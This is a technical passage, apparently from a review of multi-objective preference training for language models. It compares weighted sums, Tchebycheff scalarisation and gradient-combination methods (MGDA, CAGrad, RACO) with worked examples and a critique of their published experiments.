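*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, but that site may not maximise any weighted sum of the two amounts.

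A constraint can select such an option. In the example, B is the most helpful answer with a harmlessness of at least 0.3. *DARC* (2026) uses such a constraint to choose among candidate answers. It proves that the chosen answer is Pareto optimal, and that it also maximises a weighted sum if it is "supported" (on the outer edge of the plot, like A and C).

### Why randomised policies close the gap

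A policy that answers A or C with probability 0.5 each has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the averages of all policies fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. Its outer edge is the straight line from A to C. Always answering B is therefore no longer Pareto optimal, and maximising the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

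Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy in reinforcement learning when policies can be randomised, because the achievable average rewards then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if policies must be deterministic.

The KL penalty curves the sides of this shape but doesn't dent it. To see this, give each objective its own penalised score,

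J_i(π) = E[r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these scores equals the objective for reward weighting. A mixture of two policies uses one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. Its expected rewards are the averages of the two policies' expected rewards, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. Its KL divergence is at most the same weighted average of theirs, because KL divergence is convex. The mixture therefore scores at least the weighted average of the two policies' scores on every objective.

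The set of score vectors that some policy matches or exceeds is therefore convex. The set of vectors higher than π*'s on every objective is also convex, and if π* is Pareto optimal, the two sets don't overlap. By the hyperplane separation theorem, a hyperplane separates them. Its coefficients give non-negative weights for which no policy has a higher weighted sum than π*. Every Pareto-optimal trade-off therefore maximises some weighted sum.

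*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) derives the same coverage result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and shows that each set of weights has exactly one best policy. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states a version for language models that applies to both RLHF and DPO. This version assumes that training reaches the maximum for every set of weights and that the model can represent every distribution over answers.

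For DPO, the trade-offs in that theorem are between losses. The argument still works because each margin is linear in the answers' logits (their log-probabilities before normalisation) and −log σ(m) is convex in m. But the best trade-off between losses need not be the best trade-off between rewards, as the Borda-count examples showed.

A KL penalty also changes the sense in which the trained model is Pareto optimal. If the base model gives B any probability, so does the trained model, and moving that probability to an even mix of A and C would raise both average rewards. The trained model is therefore not on the Pareto front for rewards alone. With positive weights, however, no policy with the same or a smaller KL divergence dominates the trained model on average rewards, because such a policy would have a higher weighted objective.

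### Zero weights

When every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This may not hold when a weight is zero. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions both score 0.8 on the first objective, but they score 0.2 and 0.7 on the second. With weights of 1 and 0, their weighted sums are equal, although the second action dominates the first. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that, for language models, a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative is strictly better on every objective.

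The KL penalty breaks the tie between answers with the same weighted reward by keeping their probabilities in the same ratio as in the base model, regardless of how they score on the ignored objective. If the base model gives a harmful answer and an equally helpful harmless one equally often, the trained model will too. With the rewards above, raising the second weight from 0 to 0.1 at β = 0.05 would make the better answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

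Excluding zero weights rules out little. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy when the achievable set is a polytope. For convex sets in general, reaching every Pareto-optimal policy can require zero weights. The KL penalty makes the front curved, so its two ends, the best policies for helpfulness alone and for harmlessness alone, normally require a zero weight. A developer can still get as close to either end as they like by giving the other objective a small enough positive weight.

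### Balance on average or in every answer

In the three-answer example with equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If the base model gives each answer a probability of 1/3, the best policy gives B a probability of

e^(0.4/β) / (2 · e^(0.5/β) + e^(0.4/β)).

This is 0.31 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.05. At the lower β, A and C have a probability of 0.47 each. Training has raised both average helpfulness and average harmlessness from 0.47 in the base model to 0.49. But 94% of the answers are at one extreme or the other, and the share with a harmlessness of zero has risen from 33% to 47%.

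The objection to weighted sums holds only if the developer needs every answer to be balanced. If only the averages count, the coin flip is better than B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* notes that deciding by coin flip may be inappropriate in medical treatment. Dangerous requests are similar, because refusing the next user doesn't undo full compliance with the last one.

Always taking the answer with the highest weighted reward removes the randomness but still gives A or C. Across many prompts, a deterministic model can also balance its averages by complying with half of the requests and refusing the rest. Average scores on a test set therefore can't show whether individual answers are balanced. To check that, the developer needs each answer's score on every objective and can then, for example, count the answers that fall below a minimum on any of them.

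A preference for B may also mean that the reward scale understates how bad A is. If A's harmlessness were −2 instead of 0, its weighted reward would be 3w − 2, and B would win at helpfulness weights between 0.6 and 0.8. Whether a weighted sum can select an answer depends on how the developer scores harm. But rescaling a reward fitted to preference labels overrides what the annotators' choices implied.

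### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the weighted sum with the worst weighted shortfall. The developer sets an ideal value z_i for each objective, usually the best achievable value or slightly more, and chooses the answer that minimises

T(y) = max_i w_i · (z_i − r_i(y)).

With ideal values of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, A falls short by 0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, so its score is 0.5. C also scores 0.5. B falls short by 0.3 on both, so its score is 0.3, the best of the three. B remains the best answer for any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

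Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy in this way, even among deterministic policies. If a minimiser isn't unique, it may be only weakly Pareto optimal.

The result depends on whether the developer applies the formula before or after averaging. If the developer applies it to a policy's average rewards, the coin flip still scores better than B, because its shortfall is 0.25 on each objective against B's 0.3. To favour B, the developer has to score each answer first and use −T(y) as its reward. The rewards are then −0.5, −0.3 and −0.5, and B's probability becomes 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.05. However, at β = 0.05 average helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.40, below the base model's 0.47, so in this example the developer has to choose between balance in every answer and high averages.

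Since −T(y) is a single number, any single-reward method can train on it. The ideal values are hard to set because the shortfalls depend on the rewards' absolute levels, which preference data do not determine. The best achievable values may also differ from prompt to prompt. *GraphAllocBench* estimates the ideal values during training, while *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each reward by the lowest and highest values seen so far.

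Both also use a smooth version, which replaces the maximum with

μ · log Σ_i exp(w_i · (z_i − r_i) / μ).

A small μ approximates the worst shortfall, and a very large μ gives nearly the same ranking as a weighted sum. In the example with equal weights, B is the best single answer when μ is below about 0.61. *GraphAllocBench* found that the smooth version was the most robust of the methods it tried on highly non-convex fronts.

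### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced models

Even when every trade-off is reachable, finding the right weights can be hard. Without a KL penalty, the front in the example is the straight line from A to C. Equal weights make every point on it equally good, while any other weights select A or C. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider weighted sums harder to control than Tchebycheff scalarisation, even for randomised policies. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that, on convex polytopes, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation has exactly one optimal outcome for each set of positive weights.

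A KL penalty also removes the ties, but β determines how gradually the trade-off then changes. The table gives the average helpfulness of the best policy in the three-answer example. The average harmlessness values mirror these.

| Helpfulness weight | Average helpfulness, β = 1 | Average helpfulness, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
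| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the results are almost evenly spaced, but they cover only the middle of the range. At β = 0.05 they cover the whole range, but nearly all of the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer who trained only at weights of 0.25 and 0.75 could wrongly conclude that no intermediate trade-off exists.

Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the penalised scores move along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt and two objectives, the speed is

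√(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r_1 − r_2) / β,

where the variance is over the answers that the current policy gives. A policy that almost always gives the same answer has a variance near zero, so changing the weight barely moves it. One that splits its answers between A and C has a high variance. At β = 0.05, the speed at a weight of 0.5 is more than 700 times that at 0.25.

SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results and shifts the weights to even them out, repeating this as training continues. It was tested by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for summary quality and factual faithfulness and β = 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was on average 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this to 2.9, though with a standard deviation of 5.4. A steadier measure, the standard deviation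 of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose by 7%. The model was small and the training used PPO, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to DPO.

### Where the guarantee stops

The convexity argument requires that any mixture of two available policies is also available. A network of limited size may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture. Grand-Clément's theorem covers such restricted classes. A policy that maximises a positively weighted sum is still Pareto optimal within the class, but if the achievable set isn't convex, weighted sums may miss other Pareto-optimal policies. One remedy is to choose at random between two trained models for each prompt, which averages their expected rewards exactly. Two models may be enough for two objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*,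 a 2026 paper on sequential decisions, finds that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies suffices for K objectives.

Capacity is a bigger concern when one model has to serve every set of weights. Lee and colleagues trained such models on randomly drawn weights. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness until they drew more extreme weights.

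The guarantee is also limited because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and a trade-off that is optimal on those pairs may not be optimal on new prompts. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* makes the same point about a method that finds exact Pareto-optimal solutions without assuming convexity. In its experiment on reducing bias, that method and a weighted sum produced similar fronts, although the weighted sum needed more sets of weights to cover its front.

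When rewards are learned, the guarantee applies to the front of the estimated rewards, which may differ from the front of the true rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies annotators who give one overall judgement and may call two options incomparable. In their model, the probability of each judgement depends only on the sum and the spread of the reward gaps across objectives. With three objectives, gaps of (2, 0, 0) and (−2/3, 4/3, 4/3) therefore give the same label probabilities, although one option dominates the other only in the first case. Labelling each objective separately avoids this ambiguity.

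Finally, the theorem describes the best policy for each set of weights, which training may not find. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured gradient conflict in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Combining the objectives early in each update cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Their method processed each objective separately before applying the weights, and added a term that rewards different behaviour for different weights. It produced broader fronts than earlier methods while still using a linear weighted sum. At least on those tasks, poor optimisation caused some of the missing trade-offs, and a different scalarisation would not necessarily have fixed that.

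## Training on all objectives at once by combining gradients

Joint gradient methods are designed to avoid steps that lower the weighted loss while raising one objective's loss. They need preference pairs for every objective but no reward models.

### The shared procedure

Each step of the procedure that Vári-Kakas and colleagues use combines the gradients g_i of the separate DPO losses L_i, each computed on a batch of that objective's pairs, into one vector

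d = a_1 · g_1 + … + a_k · g_k,

which goes to the optimiser in place of the usual gradient. The methods differ in how they choose the mixing coefficients a_1, …, a_k.

Moving the parameters by −η · d, where η is a small learning rate, lowers loss i by about η · (g_i · d). The dot product g_i · d is therefore the rate at which loss i falls, and a negative value means the loss rises.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its helpfulness loss has gradient g_1 = (1, 0) while its harmlessness loss has gradient g_2 = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so a small descent step on either loss alone raises the other. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the weighted sum of the gradients is d = (0.7, 0.2). Stepping along −d lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.70 and raises the harmlessness loss at a rate of 0.15, while the weighted loss falls at a rate of 0.53.

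Equal weights can also produce this step. If four objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and a fifth has (−0.5, 1), weights of 0.2 each give (0.7, 0.2). Vári-Kakas and colleagues use a similar illustration to argue that equal weighting can override a safety objective when several related objectives conflict with it.

### MGDA: the shortest combined gradient

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, looks for the step that does the most for whichever objective gains least. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) derives it from this goal. With a penalty on the length of d, since otherwise a longer step would always look better, the problem is to

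maximise over d: min_i (g_i · d) − ½‖d‖².

The smallest of the rates g_i · d equals the smallest value of G · d over all weighted averages G of the gradients, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member. For a fixed G, the best d is G, which gives the objective a value of ½‖G‖². Because the problem is convex, the minimum and maximum can be swapped, so the solution is the shortest weighted average. The weighted averages of a set of gradients form their convex hull. With two gradients, this is the line segment between their tips, and d is the point on it nearest the origin.

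Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA to deep networks. For two objectives they give the exact solution,

a_1 = (‖g_2‖² − g_1 · g_2) / ‖g_1 − g_2‖²,

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit, and a_2 = 1 − a_1. In the example a_1 = 1.75/3.25 = 0.54, so d = (0.31, 0.46). Both losses now fall, each at a rate of 0.31. The rates are equal because the line from the origin to the nearest point meets the line between the gradients at a right angle. For more objectives, Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an iterative solver that needs only the dot products between the gradients.

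The guarantee holds because d is the shortest average of the gradients. If some g_i · d were smaller than ‖d‖², moving d slightly towards g_i would give a shorter average. Every loss therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖d‖² when d is nonzero. If d is zero, the model is Pareto critical and no small step improves every objective. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update separately and adds momentum, so its steps may not reduce every loss.

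MGDA also lets short gradients dominate the mix, which is a drawback for a developer who cares about the size of each improvement. With g_1 = (0.1, 0) and g_2 = (1, 1), the gradients don't conflict, but the shortest weighted average is g_1 alone. The second loss then falls at a rate of 0.1, whereas following g_2 would lower it at a rate of 2. A nearly optimised objective tends to have a short gradient, so it can slow improvement on the others.

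The developer's weights have no effect either. MGDA stops at the first Pareto critical point it reaches, wherever that is on the front. Minibatches add another difficulty. The coefficients depend on the same noisy gradients they multiply, so averaging the shortest vectors from many minibatches does not give the shortest vector for the average gradients. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* cites a 2022 result in which MGDA fails to converge with noisy gradients.

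### Rescaling the gradients first

One remedy for short gradients is to divide each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest weighted average. With two objectives, that average is always the midpoint of the two unit vectors. In the example, the midpoint is (0.28, 0.45), and the losses fall at rates of 0.28 and 0.31.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, use this version with PPO and call the method GAPO. They prove that when plain MGDA gives every objective a positive coefficient, it improves them all at the same rate. They also prove that the normalised version improves each objective in proportion to the length of its gradient, so objectives with steeper gradients improve faster.

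A second version, P-GAPO, lets the developer set weights and takes a fixed weighted sum of the unit gradients. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum in the example is (0.71, 0.18), and the harmlessness loss rises at a rate of 0.18, slightly faster than under ordinary loss weighting. P-GAPO corrects for gradient length but no longer computes a direction that improves every objective. In the paper's own tests, it mostly beat reward weighting at balanced weights and did slightly worse at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

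Normalising gradients by length discards information about whether an objective is nearly optimised. Vári-Kakas and colleagues' MGDA-Decoupled instead divides each gradient g_i by its loss L_i, finds the coefficients that give the shortest weighted average of these scaled gradients, and applies those coefficients to the original gradients. An objective with a small gradient relative to its loss gets a larger coefficient. The reasoning is that L_i/‖g_i‖ roughly estimates the model's distance from that objective's optimum, provided that the lowest achievable loss is close to zero.

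That condition probably doesn't hold for preference data. The expected DPO loss starts at 0.69, and if annotators pick the better answer only 70% of the time, it can't fall below 0.61. Near the optimum, the gradient approaches zero while the loss stays high, so the ratio would make a noisy objective look far from finished even after training on it had converged.

Every DPO loss starts at 0.693, so dividing by the losses has no effect at the first step, and MGDA-Decoupled takes the same step as plain MGDA. Their steps differ only once the losses differ. Suppose the helpfulness loss in the example has fallen to 0.5 and the harmlessness loss to 0.6. The coefficients are then 0.48 and 0.52, and the losses fall at rates of 0.21 and 0.42.

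With losses of 0.3 and 0.6, the coefficients are 0.31 and 0.69, and d = (−0.03, 0.69), so the helpfulness loss now rises slightly. MGDA's guarantee holds for the rescaled gradients combined in the solver's proportions, and applying the coefficients to the original gradients changes those proportions. MGDA-Decoupled therefore doesn't guarantee a step that improves every objective, although it usually produces one when the losses are similar.

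Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the variants on a problem with two parameters, where one loss is a simple bowl and the other a steep valley around a circle. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, normalised MGDA in 319 and equal weighting in 1,201. GroupDRO, which raises the weight of whichever objective has the higher loss and ignores gradient directions, took 823 steps. Plain MGDA stalled on the valley floor, where the steep loss had almost no gradient. Both losses have the same optimum, so this problem tests speed when there is no trade-off.

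### Conflict-averse descent and RACO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed a compromise between a weighted sum and MGDA, known as CAGrad. It starts from the average gradient g_0 and looks only at steps close to it:

maximise over d: min_i (g_i · d), subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c · ‖g_0‖.

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far the step may depart from g_0. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows without limit the step's direction approaches MGDA's.

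RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* by Chen and colleagues, applies CAGrad to DPO losses. It replaces the average gradient with the developer's weighted gradient and adds a clipping step. One update runs as follows:

1. Compute each objective's gradient g_i on a batch, and the weighted gradient g_0 = w_1 · g_1 + … + w_k · g_k.
2. Among all mixes G_p = p_1 · g_1 + … + p_k · g_k, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one, find the one that minimises G_p · g_0 + c · ‖g_0‖ · ‖G_p‖.
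3. Replace each p_i with the smaller of p_i and the developer's weight w_i.
4. Form the mix again with the clipped coefficients and rescale it to length c · ‖g_0‖.
5. Add this correction to g_0 and move the parameters against the result.

Swapping the minimum and maximum, as in MGDA, gives the formula in step 2. For a given mix G_p, the best allowed step starts at g_0 and moves as far as possible in the direction of G_p, and the formula gives the resulting rate of improvement. The mix with the lowest rate shows which objectives most need the correction. The search is over one coefficient per objective, however many parameters the model has, and with two objectives it requires only solving a quadratic equation.

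In the example, g_0 = (0.7, 0.2) has length 0.73, so with c = 0.4 the correction has length 0.29. The weighted step already reduces the helpfulness loss well, so step 2 puts the whole correction on harmlessness, with p = (0, 1). Rescaling g_2 to the correction's length gives (−0.13, 0.26), so d = (0.57, 0.46). The helpfulness loss then falls at a rate of 0.57 and the harmlessness loss at 0.18. The weighted loss falls at 0.49, a little slower than the 0.53 it would fall at without the correction. If c were below about 0.18, every allowed step would still raise the harmlessness loss.

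Clipping has no effect here. It turns (0, 1) into (0, 0.2), which gives a shorter vector in the same direction, and step 4 restores the length. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping has an effect only if both coefficients are positive, they differ from the developer's weights, and the gradients don't lie on one line. Both coefficients are positive when the correction is large enough to equalise the two rates of improvement, which happens in the example once c exceeds about 0.75. The table compares the steps, with a minus sign where a loss rises.

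| Method | Step d | Helpfulness loss falls at | Harmlessness loss falls at | Weighted loss falls at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.53 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Normalised MGDA | (0.28, 0.45) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | (0.57, 0.46) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| CAGrad without clipping, c = 0.8 | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
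| RACO, c = 0.8 | (0.74, 0.78) | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

At c = 0.8, the unclipped method improves both objectives equally, although the developer gave helpfulness four times the weight of harmlessness. Chen and colleagues consider this an over-correction. Clipping cuts the harmlessness coefficient from 0.89 to 0.2, which brings the correction's direction closer to that of the weighted gradient.

They also prove that, whenever clipping has an effect, it increases the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at that step. Part of this gain comes from a longer step, because a correction that points the same way as g_0 lengthens the step. At c = 0.8, the clipped step has length 1.08, the unclipped one 0.90 and the plain weighted one 0.73, so comparing them at the same learning rate favours clipping.

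### Where RACO's training ends

When c is below 1, the correction is always shorter than g_0 and can't cancel it. The weighted loss therefore falls at every sufficiently small step, and training can settle only where g_0 is zero, at a stationary point of the weighted loss. Chen and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. After T steps with learning rate η, the smallest squared length of g_0 so far is at most

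2 · L_w(θ_0) / (η · (1 − c²) · T),

where L_w(θ_0) is the weighted loss at the start. The bound is 1.2 times as large at c = 0.4 as at c = 0, and 2.8 times as large at c = 0.8. It assumes exact gradients on the whole dataset, and Chen and colleagues note that they have no such result for minibatches.

Loss weighting and RACO move towards the same stationary points. If there were only one, both methods would end with the same model, and RACO would give no lasting protection to a low-weight objective. But a neural network has many stationary points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one, so RACO can still produce a better model by taking a different path or reaching a different point.

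MGDA stops when no step improves every objective. RACO continues past that point towards the weighted optimum, although reducing the weighted loss further then makes some objective worse. RACO therefore doesn't guarantee that every objective stays at or above the base model's level.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows both effects. It has two prompts with two answers each, and the two objectives prefer opposite answers on both prompts. The objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and starting losses of 1.41 and 0.41. After one step, the losses are 1.47 and 0.37 with loss weighting, 1.39 and 0.39 with unclipped CAGrad, and 1.51 and 0.33 with RACO, which uses clipping. Clipping therefore leaves the low-weight objective with a higher loss here than no correction would.

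The weighted loss in this example has a single minimum, where the loss is 3.00 on the low-weight objective and 0.05 on the other, and all three methods are converging to it. After 100 steps, loss weighting has nearly reached it, with losses of 2.87 and 0.06, while CAGrad is at 1.77 and 0.19 and RACO is at 2.19 and 0.12. The two corrected methods, CAGrad and RACO, look more balanced because they converge more slowly. Stopping loss weighting earlier would also have left the low-weight objective with a lower loss.

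### What opposed labels leave to gain

Li and colleagues argue that pairs with opposed labels worsen the Pareto front because they produce conflicting gradients under loss weighting. Combining the gradients differently can't resolve the conflict within a pair, because any change in the margin that lowers one objective's loss raises the other's. No method can therefore bring both losses on that pair below their starting value of 0.693.

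If a dataset contained only opposed pairs, the base model would already be Pareto optimal for the training losses, so MGDA would never update it. RACO would update it if the weights were unequal, but only by improving one objective and worsening the other.

When the objectives disagree on two pairs, both losses can still fall if the pairs have different margins. In Chen and colleagues' example, the model starts with a strong preference for objective 2's answer on the second prompt and no preference on the first. Weakening that strong preference slightly helps objective 1 far more than it hurts objective 2, and a small shift towards objective 2's answer on the first prompt can offset the harm to objective 2. This is how unclipped CAGrad lowered both losses at its first step. Ordinary DPO training starts with every margin at zero, so this exchange isn't possible at that point, and any improvement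 in both losses has to come from pairs on which the objectives agree.

When both objectives label the same pairs, the first step can be written out. Let A be the agreed pairs' contribution to the gradient, which is the same for both objectives, and let O be the opposed pairs' contribution to the first objective's gradient. Their contribution to the second is −O, so

g_1 = A + O and g_2 = A − O.

With weight w on the first objective, loss weighting follows A + (2w − 1) · O, where A is the gradient from the agreed pairs and O is the first objective's gradient from the opposed pairs. At equal weights, the O term vanishes, so loss weighting starts by following the agreed pairs alone. At w = 0.8, it follows A + 0.6 · O, and the second objective gets worse if the opposed pairs dominate. When MGDA gives both objectives a positive coefficient, it removes any part of A that lies along O and follows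 the rest. A joint method therefore has the most to correct when the weights are far from equal.

A model's answers can improve in ways that the training pairs don't directly show. A model trained on pairs of blunt refusals and harmful instructions might learn to decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest, which would raise both scores on new prompts. Such gains depend on how the network generalises, and none of the theorems about these methods covers them.

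### RACO's experiments

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, a method that adapts its loss weights during training and uses neither reward models nor a base model. They trained Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, updating all the parameters. To draw the fronts, they used helpfulness or quality weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8.

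The first task was summarising Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. Quality labels came from human judgements, and the conciseness label always went to the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the dataset's 92,858 pairs. On 2,000 held-out pairs, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured each objective's preferred summary, using the average of σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)).

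RACO had the outermost front for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. When the weights were unequal, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. On Llama-3-8B with a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO improved conciseness.

Under this measure, the two objectives' scores on an opposed pair always add up to 1, so a gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Both averages can rise only if the model gets better at the agreed pairs, where one summary is both shorter and better. RACO's results therefore show that it learned more from the agreed pairs, or lost less of what it learned, than the other methods did. They don't show that it found a way to satisfy both objectives on the 60% of pairs where the objectives are opposed.

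Another experiment replaced conciseness with faithfulness to the original post. Two existing judge models scored summaries that the trained models wrote for 2,000 posts. RACO again had the better front on both models, with the largest advantage at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the first-step calculation, in which unequal weights leave more to correct.

For BeaverTails, where the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. RACO had the more favourable trade-off on all four models, as measured by the dataset's own reward models. On Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, it was the only method that consistently improved one objective without worsening the other.

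Results were more mixed in direct comparisons, where GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against each baseline's and was told to consider both objectives but put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO's win rates against the two baselines were 64% and 79% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but 58% and 43% on Qwen3-4B-Base and 48% and 46% on Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. At a weight of 0.8, its win rates ranged from 53% to 77% across all models and both baselines. Across all models and weights, 6 of the 24 win rates were below 50%.

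Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's priorities. When harmlessness has a high weight, the baselines reach slightly higher harmlessness by giving up a lot of helpfulness, and this judge favours that trade-off.

The samples also look small. The published percentages match fractions of 83 (63.86% is 53 out of 83), the number of red-teaming prompts in the Safe RLHF evaluation that Chen and colleagues followed. With 83 prompts, a true win rate of 50% would produce results between about 39% and 61% in 95% of evaluations. All six of RACO's losses fall within that range, and so do many of its wins. Only the larger differences are clear, such as the win rates of 79% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 77% on Gemma-3-4B-Base, and they favour RACO.

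RACO also needs a value for c, a parameter that loss weighting doesn't have. Chen and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. On summaries with Qwen3, results changed little between 0.35 and 0.45, though larger values made the summaries somewhat longer. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, where unclipped CAGrad put a large coefficient on the less important objective.

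### MGDA-Decoupled on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested their variants on the four UltraFeedback objectives, using Gemma-2-2b-it and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The four answers to each prompt make six possible pairs, and each objective's dataset contained the pairs whose scores on that objective differed. They trained for one pass through the largest of the four datasets, repeating examples from the others. They set β to 0.5 because training was unstable at lower values. The learning rate is given as 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the paper's main text but 1 × 10⁻⁷ in its appendix.

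In the same GPT-4o comparisons that tested summed-score labelling, MGDA-Decoupled raised Gemma's win rate minus loss rate for overall quality by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model. This was the only statistically significant gain on Gemma. On Qwen, every method made a statistically significant gain, with MGDA-Decoupled gaining 4.7 points and normalised MGDA 4.1.

MGDA-Decoupled's overall lead over equal loss weighting was smaller, about 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. The table gives wins minus losses for each objective, in percentage points.

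| Objective | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Gemma, equal weights | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 6.6 | 5.9 | −52.0 | −53.4 |
| Honesty | 5.6 | 5.2 | −43.7 | −44.5 |
| Helpfulness | 19.4 | 19.1 | −57.1 | −57.4 |
| Truthfulness | 12.2 | 11.9 | −51.4 | −51.7 |

MGDA-Decoupled leads in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues call this strict dominance and take it as a sign that the method gets closer to the Pareto front. They may be right, but they report significance only against the starting model, not against equal weights. With 15,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points from sampling alone. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the error in the difference, but the eight leads are not independent, because all four objectives are scored on the same answers. The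 results are compatible with either a small real advantage or none.

The language-model experiments also leave out plain MGDA, which takes the same first step as MGDA-Decoupled. They therefore can't show whether dividing by the losses improves on plain MGDA.

UltraFeedback may be poorly suited to showing a large effect, because honesty and truthfulness often agree, all four datasets draw on the same answers, and both models had already been instruction-tuned. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect a larger benefit for objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With more conflict, a joint method has more opportunities to avoid steps that would harm an objective. But if the conflict comes from opposing labels, there are also fewer pairs that can improve both objectives.

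### The cost of separate gradients

Joint methods need a separate backward pass for each objective, as Liu and colleagues note, while loss weighting can add the losses first and do one pass. When there are many objectives, Liu and colleagues suggest computing separate gradients for only a random few at each step and treating the rest as a group. Sener and Koltun use one backward pass by comparing gradients at a shared internal layer, but they designed this method for networks with a separate output part for each task.

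Choosing the coefficients takes little time by comparison, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the extra time negligible with four objectives. Memory can be a tighter limit, since the method has to hold several gradients, each as large as the model. GAPO avoids this by comparing only the gradients of the last layer. Its guarantee then covers only that layer, so a combination of gradients that helps both objectives there may not help both across the whole network.

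*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) goes further and calls gradient comparison infeasible for large models. It estimates that the comparison would take about 10¹² operations per step with ten objectives and ten billion parameters. But training itself takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a batch of 10,000 tokens takes about 600 times as many operations as the comparison. Chen and colleagues' experiments with full gradients on models of up to 8 billion parameters are also evidence against the claim.

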